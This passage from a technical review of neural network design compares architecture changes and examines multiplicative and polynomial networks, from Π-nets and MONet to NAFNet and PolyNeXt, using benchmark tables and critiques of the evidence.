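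Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a more convincing test. The study added Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, and trained models with and without them at their two best learning rates. In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average benchmark score than the best run without them, so tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

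Comparing two networks before training ends can also misidentify the better one. The learning rate usually falls toward the end of training, and Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross during that fall, sometimes more than once.

### Specialized code for one side

For small operations such as elementwise products, a graphics processor often takes longer to read and write the numbers than to do the arithmetic. A fused kernel is code that combines several operations in one pass and avoids storing the intermediate results. Fused kernels are available for common layers but often not for new ones.

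Canon layers show how much the implementation affects a comparison at equal time. A first, simple implementation added 12.4% to the time of the forward pass and 14.1% to that of the backward pass. After Allen-Zhu fused the layers with neighboring operations, without changing the mathematics, they added 2.1–3.3% to the time of a training step.

A bilinear layer does less arithmetic than SwiGLU because it skips the Swish, but it could still run slower if only SwiGLU had fused code. Dehghani and colleagues point out that popular designs tend to keep this advantage, because people work on speeding up what they already use. Comparing layers at equal operations is therefore a fairer test of a new idea, though deciding whether to use the layer today requires a comparison at equal running time.

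How a change is implemented may affect accuracy as well as speed. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that most proposed changes to the transformer brought no meaningful improvement when tested in a shared setting. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or developed in the codebase the researchers used. The researchers suspected that the gains depended on implementation details.

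### Rankings that change with size

The gated models that Tay and colleagues trained had an advantage in loss at every size except the largest.

| Size | Parameters, standard | Parameters, gated | Loss, standard | Loss, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 26 million | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Small | 60 million | 77 million | 2.02 | 1.97 |
| Base | 223 million | 248 million | 1.75 | 1.71 |
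| Large | 738 million | 748 million | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 2.85 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |

Part of this is due to poor matching, since the tiny gated model had over 60% more parameters than the model it was compared with. But the two large models were almost the same size, and gating still lowered the loss by 0.05 there, though the advantage disappeared at XL. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the gated model scored four points lower at the large size, despite its lower loss, and 1.4 points higher at XL.

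The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the tiny size, but its loss was 0.06 higher at XL. Performer, which replaces softmax attention with an approximation that takes less compute, reduced its loss by only 0.07 from base to large, half as much as the standard transformer. Tay and colleagues concluded that small changes such as gating mostly preserve how a transformer scales, and that large changes to attention are risky.

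Later work has found that gains can shrink or grow with scale. The speedup from the best optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The benefit of Canon layers was mostly invisible at 1.3 billion parameters with 100 billion training tokens, but clear with 1 trillion tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, seven changes that raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters also raised it at 3 billion, but their ranking changed considerably.

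Fitting a curve through several model sizes is better than relying on one size, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Lourie and colleagues compared normalizing before each sublayer with normalizing after it. Normalizing before was better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate value of E for each design, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed, and normalizing after did better beyond that point. When they fitted one shared E, the curves did not cross. Because results from small models provide very little information about E, Lourie and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison near the sizes they tested.

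In the *ArchSpace* experiments, Wang and colleagues fitted curves to runs at five compute budgets, then predicted the loss of models trained with up to about ten times the largest budget. Every prediction was within 0.5%, which is accurate enough to plan a training run. But the predicted loss of the largest model was 0.008 too high for one design and 0.012 too low for the other. A comparison based on those predictions would have been off by 0.020, more than the 0.016 gap in the example above.

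## Multiplicative interactions: what a product of two inputs adds

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input. Many networks instead multiply two different inputs, such as an image and a question about it. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) described these designs with one formula and measured what they add to standard networks. The networks it tested kept their activation functions, so the results don't show whether a product can replace them. Later experiments tested this by removing the activation functions.

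### One formula for several designs

The usual way to combine two inputs x and z is to join them into one long vector and apply a linear layer. Each output is then a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a weighted sum of the entries of z, so a change in x has the same effect whatever z is. Jayakumar and colleagues add a product term:

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

U and V are matrices, b is a vector and W is a tensor with three indices. (Here, W and V are not the two matrices of a bilinear layer.) Output k of the product term is the sum of zᵢWᵢⱼₖxⱼ over all i and j, so W holds a separate weight for each combination of zᵢ, xⱼ and output k.

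Regrouping the terms gives f(x, z) = (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b). For a fixed z, this is a linear layer in x, with a matrix and a bias that depend on z. A hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, also makes a layer's weights depend on an input. The two designs are identical if the generating network and the layer it controls are both linear maps with a bias.

The full tensor has many weights, and restricting the matrix that z generates leads to designs with fewer. The weight counts below assume that z has 64 entries and that x and the output have 512 each.

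| Matrix generated from z | Design | Weights in the product term |
|---|---|---|
| Any matrix | Hypernetwork | 16.8 million |
| Diagonal matrix | Gating | 32,768 |
| One number times the identity | Feature-wise scaling | 64 |

A diagonal matrix multiplies each entry of x by its own factor, so the product term becomes a ⊙ x, where a is a linear map of z. Gated layers usually also pass a through a sigmoid. Feature-wise scaling uses one factor for a whole group of numbers, such as all the positions in one channel of an image network. FiLM does this to adjust how a network processes an image based on the text of a question.

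### Two inputs, or two maps of one input

When x and z are different inputs, the product term is linear in each of them, so doubling x while holding z fixed doubles the term. When z = x, the term is quadratic in x, as in a bilinear layer.

Using one input instead of two also nearly halves the number of distinct coefficients. With two inputs, z₁x₂ and z₂x₁ are different terms, and each can have its own weight. With one input, both become x₁x₂, so only the sum of their weights matters.

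A bilinear layer can still multiply two different inputs, x and z, if they are joined in one vector and one of the layer's matrices acts only on x and the other only on z. The layer doesn't enforce this separation, so training may also produce products of x with itself and of z with itself.

### Functions that ReLU networks only approximate

The dot product x·z = x₁z₁ + … + x_d z_d is a simple example of what the product term adds. A multiplicative layer computes it exactly with d weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A bilinear layer that receives x and z joined into one vector needs d hidden units, one for each product. A ReLU network of any size can't compute it exactly, because its output consists of finitely many linear pieces and the dot product is curved.

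Jayakumar and colleagues prove more generally that replacing all the linear layers of a ReLU network with multiplicative layers strictly enlarges the set of functions such networks can represent exactly. The new networks can still represent every function the old ones could, because setting W to zero gives back the linear layer. As an example of a function that only the new networks can represent, they use x² instead of the dot product. Their proof assumes that a ReLU network has a kink wherever one of its units switches on, but kinks can cancel, as in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. The theorem is still true because x², like the dot product, is not made of finitely many linear pieces.

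Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of functions means little by itself, since adding an exotic activation function would also enlarge it. ReLU networks can approximate the dot product to any accuracy on a bounded region, so the practical question is how large they have to be. Jayakumar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random inputs and recorded how many parameters were needed to reduce the mean squared error to 0.1. For dot products and gating, this number seemed to grow exponentially with input length for ReLU networks, but only quadratically for multiplicative ones. For addition, the ReLU networks needed fewer parameters.

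The exponential growth for dot products probably comes from training, which lasted only 6,000 steps. A ReLU network can approximate the dot product with a number of units that grows only polynomially with d. Each product xᵢzᵢ is a difference of two squares by the identity for uv, so the network can do this by fitting 2d parabolas, each a function of a single number.

### Adding products to standard networks

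In their larger experiments, Jayakumar and colleagues replaced one or two linear layers in an existing network with multiplicative ones. In one experiment, a single agent learned all 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab-30 at once. The tasks involve navigation, memory and laser tag in a 3D world. The researchers made the agent's final layer, which chooses actions and estimates future reward, a product of the agent's internal state and a context vector. The agent reached 73% of human performance, with the score on each task capped at 100%. This matched the best earlier method, PopArt, which needs a separate value estimate for each task and rescales the rewards.

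The context vector could come from the identity of the task or from the agent's own state, and using the state worked at least as well. With the state as context, the layer multiplies two maps of the same input, one of which has passed through ReLU, so it resembles a gated linear unit more than a combination of two separate sources.

They also tested language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The baseline was an LSTM with 2,048 hidden units.

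| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88 million | 36.7 |
| With a multiplicative output layer | 105 million | 33.7 |
| With multiplicative input and output layers | 110 million | 30.3 |

The output layer multiplied the LSTM's 2,048 outputs by a context vector of 32 numbers to produce a vector of 256 numbers. This takes about 16.8 million weights (32 × 2,048 × 256), which are nearly all the parameters added in the second row. A context vector of 2,048 numbers would have taken over a billion weights.

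The compared models differ in parameter count, but Jayakumar and colleagues ran a control. Adding 1,000 hidden units to the LSTM, which takes about as many parameters as adding both multiplicative layers, improved perplexity by only 1 point, compared with about 6 for the layers. Most of the gain therefore came from how the added parameters were used rather than from their number. All the models were recurrent, and a larger transformer of the time had already reached a perplexity of 18.3, so the gain may not carry over to transformers.

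The networks in all of these experiments kept ReLU, and the agent and the language model also kept the LSTM, which already contains sigmoids and elementwise products. The results are therefore evidence for adding products to a standard network, but they don't show how well the network would work with products alone.

### Removing every activation function

In *Rewrite the Stars*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, to test whether products alone supply enough nonlinearity. Each block of their simple network, DemoNet, mixes neighboring positions, applies two linear maps, combines the two results and maps them back to the original width. One version multiplies the results and the other adds them, with GELU on one of the two branches. Both versions have the same weight matrices and therefore the same number of parameters.

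Ma and colleagues also designed StarNet, a more refined family of small networks for phones, and ran some of the same tests on its largest member, StarNet-S4.

| Network | Product, with activations | Product, without | Sum, with activations | Sum, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoNet, width 192, 12 blocks | 71.7% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 32.4% |
| StarNet-S4 | 78.4% | 75.6% | 75.3% | not tested |

Removing the activation functions from DemoNet cuts its accuracy by more than half when the network adds its branches, but by 1.2 points when it multiplies them. Without LayerNorm, the activation-free adding network would be a linear classifier. The multiplying network also contains LayerNorm, so it is activation-free but not fully polynomial.

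The loss of 1.2 points is the largest among the 13 sizes of DemoNet that Ma and colleagues tested, and the average loss is about 0.3 points. Three networks of width 192, with 16, 18 and 22 blocks, did slightly better without activation functions. Ma and colleagues also count the network with 14 blocks as an improvement, but its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. Differences this small could be noise, since the tables give a single accuracy for each size.

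StarNet-S4 lost 2.8 points of accuracy when every activation function except one in its first layer was removed, which is a substantial loss for a small network. With 7.5 million parameters, it became less accurate than a StarNet with 5.8 million parameters that kept its activation functions (77.3%), though it remained more accurate than one with 3.7 million (74.8%). Removing the activation functions reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the products with sums, so in this network neither fully replaces the other.

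Normalization may be one reason for the larger loss. DemoNet's LayerNorm adds nonlinearity when the network runs, whereas StarNet's batch normalization adds none because it divides by fixed constants once training is over. But the two networks also differ in layout, activation functions and training settings, and no experiment separated these effects.

Ma and colleagues attribute the strength of products to the number of terms they create. A product of two linear maps of d inputs contains about d²/2 different terms, and stacking layers raises the number so quickly that they call it nearly infinite. But the weights cannot set all those coefficients independently, which is also why a high degree overstates a network's flexibility. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be why so many terms bring only moderate gains in accuracy.

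### Products between tokens and within a token

In transformers, it can matter which quantities the network multiplies. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contains pairs of an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ = f(xᵢ), followed by a new input, the query, whose label the model must predict. Much of the theory uses linear attention, which drops the softmax and uses the query-key scores directly as attention weights.

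Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) proved in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* that linear attention of any depth predicts no better, on average, than the best linear function of the query. In their setup, tokens attend only to the examples, so the query never affects the examples' vectors. Each layer multiplies the query by numbers computed from the examples but never by itself, so the prediction is linear in the query. Six layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 729 in the prompt, but the higher degrees come entirely from the examples.

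A bilinear feed-forward layer supplies the missing products, because it multiplies two maps of the same token. Sun and colleagues show how one such layer, followed by one layer of linear attention, can learn quadratic functions in context:

1. The bilinear layer computes every product xⱼxₖ within each token. It also computes (xⱼ − 1)(xⱼ + 1) = xⱼ² − 1, using a constant 1 in the input.
2. The label is now a linear function of these new features, so the attention layer only has to solve a linear problem. It does so with one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples.

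The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. By contrast, even the best linear function has an average squared error of 14 on the random quadratics in four variables that Sun and colleagues used.

The vectors must have room for all the features, which number 15 for four variables and 5,151 for 100. Deeper models can use shorter vectors, because successive blocks can each work on some of the features and refine the prediction. In experiments with four variables and vectors of only 12 entries, deep bilinear transformers learned the quadratics, while a six-layer linear transformer did far worse.

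More data cannot make up for the missing products. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified linear attention layer trained on labels that are a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The layer learns only the linear part of the function, and the rest acts as noise. For example, if the label is the cube of a standard normal variable g, the linear part is 3g, and 40% of the average squared label remains unexplained however many examples or training tasks the model gets. If the label is g², which has no linear part, the layer learns nothing.

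Sun and colleagues extend their argument from the bilinear layer to other feed-forward layers, provided that these can compute the features the task needs. Nonlinear attention can also help without any feed-forward layers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer attention-only networks to fit piecewise linear functions, and those with ReLU or softmax in the attention did noticeably better than purely linear ones.

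## Π-nets and their successors in image recognition

Researchers built the activation-free networks in the previous section by removing the activation functions from ordinary designs. In *Π-nets*, Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) instead started with the general polynomial of a chosen degree and looked for a network that could compute a useful part of it with few weights. Without activation functions, these networks were clearly less accurate than standard ones at recognizing images. Their successors came much closer over the next five years, but a gap remained.

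### From the full polynomial to shared factors

A general polynomial of degree N has one coefficient for every product of up to N inputs. A grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels gives 784 inputs, so a polynomial of degree 4 has about 16 billion coefficients for each output, or about 160 billion for a classifier with ten classes.

Π-nets avoid this by building the coefficients from a much smaller set of weights. For the terms of degree three, a hidden unit computes three weighted sums of the input, called u, v and w, and multiplies them. The product uvw contains every product of three inputs, but all its coefficients come from 3 × 784 weights. Each output is a weighted sum of k such units. This is the CP decomposition, a standard way of writing a tensor as a sum of products of vectors. With enough units it can represent any cubic, but it uses fewer weights only when k is small.

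The terms of lower degree need factors as well. If each degree had its own, a polynomial of degree 4 would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 weighted sums per unit. In a Π-net, the degrees share them. The simplest version, CCP (coupled CP decomposition), gets all its terms up to degree three from the same u, v and w:

u + uv + uw + uvw = u(1 + v)(1 + w)

A polynomial of degree N now needs only N weighted sums per unit. In their survey of the Hadamard product, Chrysos and colleagues describe this as a reduction from order N² to order N. For 784 pixels, degree 4 and 100 units, the shared factors have 313,600 weights, and each output adds 100 more weights and a constant.

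The right-hand side of the equation shows that a CCP unit is a product of weighted sums, most with a constant added. It is therefore a pi-sigma unit of the kind Shin and Ghosh introduced in 1991, but it has no activation function.

### The recursion

The network multiplies in one factor at a time. Let x be the input and hₙ the vector of hidden units after step n. CCP computes

h₁ = U₁x, then hₙ = (Uₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁,

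and the output is Ch_N + β. Training sets the matrices Uₙ and C and the vector β.

Take an input with two entries and two hidden units. Let U₁ have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), U₂ have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and U₃ have rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). For x = (2, 1), the steps are:

| Step n | Uₙx | hₙ | First entry of hₙ as a polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | x₁ |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (4, 3) | x₁ + x₁x₂ |
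| 3 | (1, 3) | (8, 12) | x₁ + x₁² + x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² |

Each step multiplies by the original input again, so it raises the degree by one. Stopping after step 2 gives a polynomial of degree 2.

In CCP, the hidden units never mix before the output. The second main version, NCP (nested coupled CP decomposition), mixes them at every step with a matrix Sₙ:

h₁ = (A₁x) ⊙ b₁, then hₙ = (Aₙx) ⊙ (Sₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ).

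The second factor is an ordinary linear layer with a bias. An existing network can therefore become an NCP if each of its layers is multiplied by a linear map of the network's input.

If the example uses the matrices U₁, U₂ and U₃ as A₁, A₂ and A₃, and every entry of Sₙ and bₙ is 1, then h₂ = (4, 8) and h₃ = (13, 39). The second entry of h₃ is s(1 + s + s²), where s = x₁ + x₂. The factor 1 + s + s² is never zero, so it cannot be written as a product of two real weighted sums, and no single CCP unit can compute this polynomial. Mixing requires k² more weights per step.

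A third version, NCP-Skip, adds hₙ₋₁ to the result, as a residual connection does. In *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, a longer account of the same work, Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020) trained all three versions to generate images and found that they produced images of similar quality. They used NCP for most image generation and NCP-Skip for classification.

Π-nets reach high degrees by stacking polynomials, which multiplies their degrees, just as stacking bilinear layers does. A stack of eight degree-two polynomials has degree 256, which a single CCP would need 256 steps to reach. Chrysos and colleagues call the stack a "product of polynomials", although it composes the polynomials and multiplies only their degrees. A stack of degree-two Π-nets is nearly the same as a stack of bilinear layers with residual connections. For images, convolutions replace the full matrices.

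### Results without activation functions

Chrysos and colleagues tested Π-nets as classifiers by modifying ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with residual connections. They removed its activation functions, which left blocks of the form x + Cx, then added a product to each block, giving x + Cx + (Cx) ⊙ x. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

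The original ResNet18 correctly classified 94.5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 76.9% of those in CIFAR-100. Without activation functions or products, it classified 39.1% and 16.8% correctly. Chrysos and colleagues described the networks with products as close to the original. In measurements that Chrysos published with other colleagues in 2023, those networks reached 90.7% and 67.7%. The products therefore made up for most of the loss, but "close" overstates the result on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was still 9.2 percentage points below the original.

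Raising the degree of each block above two lowered accuracy. Chrysos and colleagues suspected overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Eight blocks of degree three already give a polynomial of degree 6,561.

They also built an image generator with no activation functions except a single tanh at the output. It produced plausible clothes and faces, but the only evidence is sample images, and its training relied on feedback from a standard network.

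The best activation-free result came from compressing and reconstructing 3D meshes. The standard network had an average error of 0.635 mm, while the Π-net reached 0.474 mm without activation functions and 0.476 mm with them. The Π-net was not fully polynomial, however, because it normalized its quadratic terms with statistics computed from each input.

### Results with activation functions kept

Most of the early results that drew attention to Π-nets came from adding products to strong existing networks while keeping their activation functions.

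| Task | Measure | Standard network | With products added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (ResNet50) | error | 23.57% | 22.88% |
| Face generation (StyleGAN) | FID | 7.15 | 6.82 |
| CIFAR-10 image generation (SNGAN) | FID | 19.06 | 16.79 |
| Face identification among a million others (ArcFace) | accuracy | 98.28% | 98.78% |

StyleGAN was already a Π-net in structure, since each of its layers multiplies the image features by a linear map of a shared vector. Chrysos and colleagues argue that this structure is why StyleGAN improved on its predecessor. They made the network that produces the shared vector a polynomial too, which further lowered the FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

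Chrysos and colleagues call the increase in model size extremely small, but the stored model grew by 37%, from 50 to 69 megabytes. It also processed 12% fewer images per second. Some of the 0.7-point gain on ImageNet may come from the extra weights.

Other experiments kept accuracy the same with fewer parameters. Chrysos and colleagues report in the longer account that a network with products and 6.0 million parameters matched ResNet18, which has 11.2 million, on CIFAR-10. However, size has little effect on accuracy for this dataset. ResNet34, with 21.3 million parameters, scored only 0.3 points higher than ResNet18, so a smaller network without products might also have nearly matched ResNet18.

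Like the experiments of Jayakumar and colleagues, these results support adding products to a standard network, not removing its activation functions.

### Which patterns the networks learn first

Standard networks learn slow variations in a function before rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. In an image, rapid variations (high frequencies) are fine details such as edges and texture. Choraria and colleagues found that Π-nets learn high frequencies sooner than standard networks do.

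Their theory applies to very wide two-layer networks, where training reduces the error at each frequency at a separate rate. For inputs on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions, earlier work had found that the rate for a ReLU network falls with the frequency k like k^−(d+1). Choraria and colleagues proved that if a network multiplies two ReLU layers, the rate falls no faster than k^−(d/2+2) for most frequencies. With d = 10, doubling the frequency makes learning about 2,000 times slower for the ReLU network and at most about 130 times slower for the network with the product. The result requires k to be much larger than d, which they acknowledge may not hold for images. It also relies on ReLU, so it describes the effect of adding a product to a network that still has activation functions.

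Experiments on smaller networks agreed with the theory. When trained on a sum of ten sine waves, a six-layer Π-net learned the high frequencies sooner than a standard network of the same depth. A Π-net with three product layers also learned them sooner than a standard network with nine layers and more parameters.

In another test, a network had to reproduce a noisy photograph, and the researchers compared its output with the clean version during training. At their best, both kinds of network came equally close to the clean photograph, but the Π-net got there in about half the steps. Its output then got worse because it began to reproduce the noise.

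The same thing happened when Choraria and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using labels corrupted with noise of different frequencies. Adding one product layer made a network fit the high-frequency noise sooner. This may explain the overfitting in activation-free Π-nets, although Choraria and colleagues left open whether the faster learning harms accuracy on new data.

### What regularization repaired

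Activation-free Π-nets could classify all their training images correctly and still do poorly on new ones. Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, treated this with regularization, a general name for methods that reduce overfitting. Their R-PolyNets have the same multiplications as Π-nets, with these additions:

- Normalization, using statistics of the single image for 80% of the channels in the early layers and statistics of the whole training batch for the rest.
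- Smaller starting weights.
- Max pooling after every block but the last, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.
- DropBlock, which blanks out random regions of the features during training.
- Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct class.

| Dataset | ResNet18 | Π-net | R-PolyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 94.5% |
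| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 67.7% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | 74.1% | 56.3% | 82.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.5% | 50.2% | 61.5% |
| ImageNet | 69.8% | 65.3% | 70.2% |

All the networks have 11 to 13 million parameters, and neither the Π-nets nor the R-PolyNets have activation functions. Regularization helped most where data was scarce, as in STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images. On CIFAR-10 with 50 training images per class, it raised accuracy from 31.4% to 48.4%.

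Normalization seems to have mattered more than how the starting weights were chosen. With all the other measures in place, five ways of choosing the starting weights gave accuracies between 76.5% and 76.9% on CIFAR-100. In a related design, D-PolyNets, leaving out normalization and label smoothing lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%.

Chrysos and colleagues also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.4% to 95.0% by going from four blocks to ten, which increased the total degree from 16 to 1,024. In the 2020 experiments, raising the degree inside each block had lowered accuracy, so total degree alone doesn't determine accuracy. Higher-degree blocks were still less stable to train in 2023.

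D-PolyNets reach higher degrees by multiplying the outputs of earlier blocks into later ones. They matched R-PolyNets on the smaller datasets with about 7 million parameters instead of 12 million, but on ImageNet they used only 1 million fewer.

This comparison doesn't establish that products had caught up with ReLU, for two reasons. The ResNet18 had none of the added regularization, which probably explains much of its deficit on STL-10. Max pooling also brings back a nonlinearity very similar to the one the design removes, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b) = b + ReLU(a − b). R-PolyNets are therefore activation-free but not fully polynomial, and max pooling may partly substitute for the missing activation functions.

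### MONet

The accuracy of R-PolyNets was still that of a network from 2016. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, moved to a more recent layout, which keeps a vector for each patch of the image, as a transformer does. Their network, MONet, has neither attention nor max pooling between its blocks. Its basic unit, the Mu-Layer, computes

C[(Ax) ⊙ (BDx) + Ax] = C[(Ax) ⊙ (BDx + 1)]

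for each patch vector x, where 1 is a vector of ones. This is a bilinear layer with a constant added to one factor, which preserves the terms of degree one. The matrix D first maps x to a shorter vector and B expands it again, which saves weights. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, making that vector 16 times shorter cut the model from 53 to 22 million parameters and lowered accuracy only from 83.2% to 82.3%.

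A MONet block contains two Mu-Layers with LayerNorm between them. The first also shifts parts of each vector to neighboring patches, which lets information move across the image. Replacing one Mu-Layer in each block with a linear layer reduced accuracy on the 100-class subset from 82.9% to 67.6%, and replacing both reduced it to 55.1%. The replacements had about a quarter fewer weights, which is unlikely to explain such large drops in accuracy.

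On the full ImageNet, MONet reached 77.0% accuracy with 10.3 million parameters and 81.3% with 32.9 million. The smaller model was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than an R-PolyNet with slightly more parameters. Not all of this gain came from the new layer, because MONet also used 2.8 billion operations per image instead of 1.9 billion, was trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 100, and had stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

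MONet also handled damaged images well. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression, the larger model had an error score of 49.7. The best standard network in the comparison scored 51.9, and an R-PolyNet scored 73.8. Ordinary image damage therefore did not cause the runaway growth that polynomials are prone to, perhaps because of LayerNorm.

Cheng and colleagues also used a polynomial model to recover the equations behind a simulated curve of predator and prey populations. From 100 points on the curve, the model found the coefficients to within about 0.00001. This is a favorable case because the equations are themselves quadratic polynomials in two variables. Reading off the coefficients in this way would be useless for an image classifier with billions of terms.

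### DTTN

MONet and R-PolyNets apply input-dependent normalization to a factor before the multiplication, so the product no longer expands into a polynomial with fixed coefficients. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) returned to a design that could be written out as a polynomial.

Each block of Nie's network, DTTN, sends the features through two branches. One mixes neighboring positions and then the channels, and the other does so in the opposite order. The block multiplies the results, applies a linear map and adds the input back. Reversing the order in one branch cuts its computation to about a third of the other's. The only normalization the network requires is batch normalization, which leaves the trained network a polynomial.

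DTTN models range from 34 blocks in the smallest to 56 in the largest, and each block has one multiplication. An optional LayerNorm can follow the multiplication. Nie reports that it improves accuracy and speeds up training, but a network that includes it is not a polynomial. The largest model reached 82.4% accuracy on ImageNet with 35.9 million parameters.

### The gap before 2026

The MONet and DTTN papers both describe their networks as comparable to modern ones, but that depends on which networks they are compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared MONet with CycleMLP, a 2022 network with 28.8 million parameters and 4.4 billion operations that also reached 81.3%. Wang and colleagues compared DTTN with stronger networks, including the convolutional networks ConvNeXt, ConvFormer and MogaNet. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks trained without extra images.

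| Network | Year | Activation functions | Parameters | Operations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MogaNet-T | 2024 | yes | 5.2 million | 1.1 billion | 79.0% |
| DTTN-T | 2025 | no | 7.1 million | 2.3 billion | 77.9% |
| MONet-T | 2024 | no | 10.3 million | 2.8 billion | 77.0% |
| DTTN-S | 2025 | no | 12.3 million | 4.1 billion | 79.4% |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 2024 | yes | 27 million | 3.9 billion | 83.0% |
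| ConvNeXt-T | 2022 | yes | 29 million | 4.5 billion | 82.1% |
| MONet-S | 2024 | no | 32.9 million | 6.8 billion | 81.3% |
| DTTN-L | 2025 | no | 35.9 million | 12.3 billion | 82.4% |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 2024 | yes | 40 million | 7.6 billion | 84.1% |

The activation-free networks scored one to two points lower than networks with activation functions and a similar number of parameters. DTTN-T was 1.1 points below MogaNet-T, which is smaller. MONet-S was 1.7 points below ConvFormer-S18, and DTTN-L was 1.7 points below ConvFormer-S36.

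The difference in computation was larger. DTTN-T needed twice as many operations as MogaNet-T, and DTTN-L needed three times as many as ConvFormer-S18 but was 0.6 points less accurate. DTTN-S and ConvFormer-S18 both needed about 4 billion operations, and DTTN-S was 3.6 points less accurate, although it had fewer than half the parameters.

The table cannot show how much of this gap came from the missing activation functions. MONet and DTTN differ in overall layout from the standard networks, which researchers had spent far more effort refining. PolyNeXt, which closed the gap in 2026, started from a standard layout and replaced its activation functions and softmax, but it also made the network deeper and narrower and added skip connections and scaling to stabilize training.

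## Image models without activation functions that match standard ones

Networks without activation functions caught up with standard ones in image restoration before they did in image recognition. In 2022, Chen, Chu and colleagues presented NAFNet (Nonlinear Activation Free Network) in *Simple Baselines for Image Restoration*, and it set records for removing noise and blur from photographs. In 2025, Chrysos and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether polynomial networks could match the best networks without using activation functions. PolyNeXt, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, matched or beat two strong standard networks of equal size in image recognition.

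### NAFNet

Chen and colleagues started from a plain convolutional network with ReLU and changed one part at a time. They tested the network on SIDD, a set of noisy smartphone photographs, and GoPro, a set of blurred ones. They scored the restored images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of one decibel (dB) means about 21% less squared error.

| Change, each added to the last | SIDD | GoPro |
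|---|---|---|
| Plain network with ReLU | 39.29 | 28.51 |
| Add LayerNorm, raise the learning rate tenfold | 39.73 | 31.90 |
| Replace ReLU with GELU | 39.71 | 32.11 |
| Add channel attention | 39.85 | 32.35 |
| Replace GELU with a product | 39.93 | 32.76 |
| Simplify the channel attention | 39.96 | 32.85 |

The product, called SimpleGate, splits the channels into two halves and multiplies one by the other. In the feed-forward part of each block, one linear map produces both halves and another acts on their product, so this part is a bilinear layer applied at every pixel. Standard channel attention averages each channel over the image, and a small network with ReLU and a sigmoid turns the averages into one multiplier per channel. The simplified version replaces this network with a single linear map.

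Removing the activation functions raised both scores, but LayerNorm contributed far more. Without it, training was unstable at the higher learning rate.

On GoPro, a larger NAFNet reached 33.69 dB, compared with 33.40 for Chen and colleagues' own network with GELU and 33.31 for the previous best network, which needed 12 times as many operations as NAFNet. On SIDD, NAFNet and the GELU network both reached 40.30 dB, compared with 40.02 for the previous best, so the gain there came from the simpler layout and not from the products.

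They also tried putting an activation function back on one half of the product. None of the four functions changed the SIDD score by more than 0.03 dB, and all lowered the GoPro score, by 0.11 to 0.35 dB. Esaulov and Esfahani (2025), in *A Comparative Study of NAFNet Baselines for Image Restoration*, ran similar tests on small CIFAR-10 images with added noise and blur. They too found that the product worked better than conventional activation functions and that LayerNorm was important for stable training.

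Restoration is probably an easier case than recognition. The damaged photograph is already close to the right answer, so the network only has to compute a correction.

### The modules of PolyNeXt

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced PolyNeXt's main competitors, ConvFormer and CAFormer. Both use MetaFormer, a general layout that alternates a mixer, which moves information between positions in the image, with a feed-forward sublayer. ConvFormer uses convolutions as its mixers. CAFormer uses convolutions in the first two of its four stages and softmax attention in the last two, where the resolution is lower.

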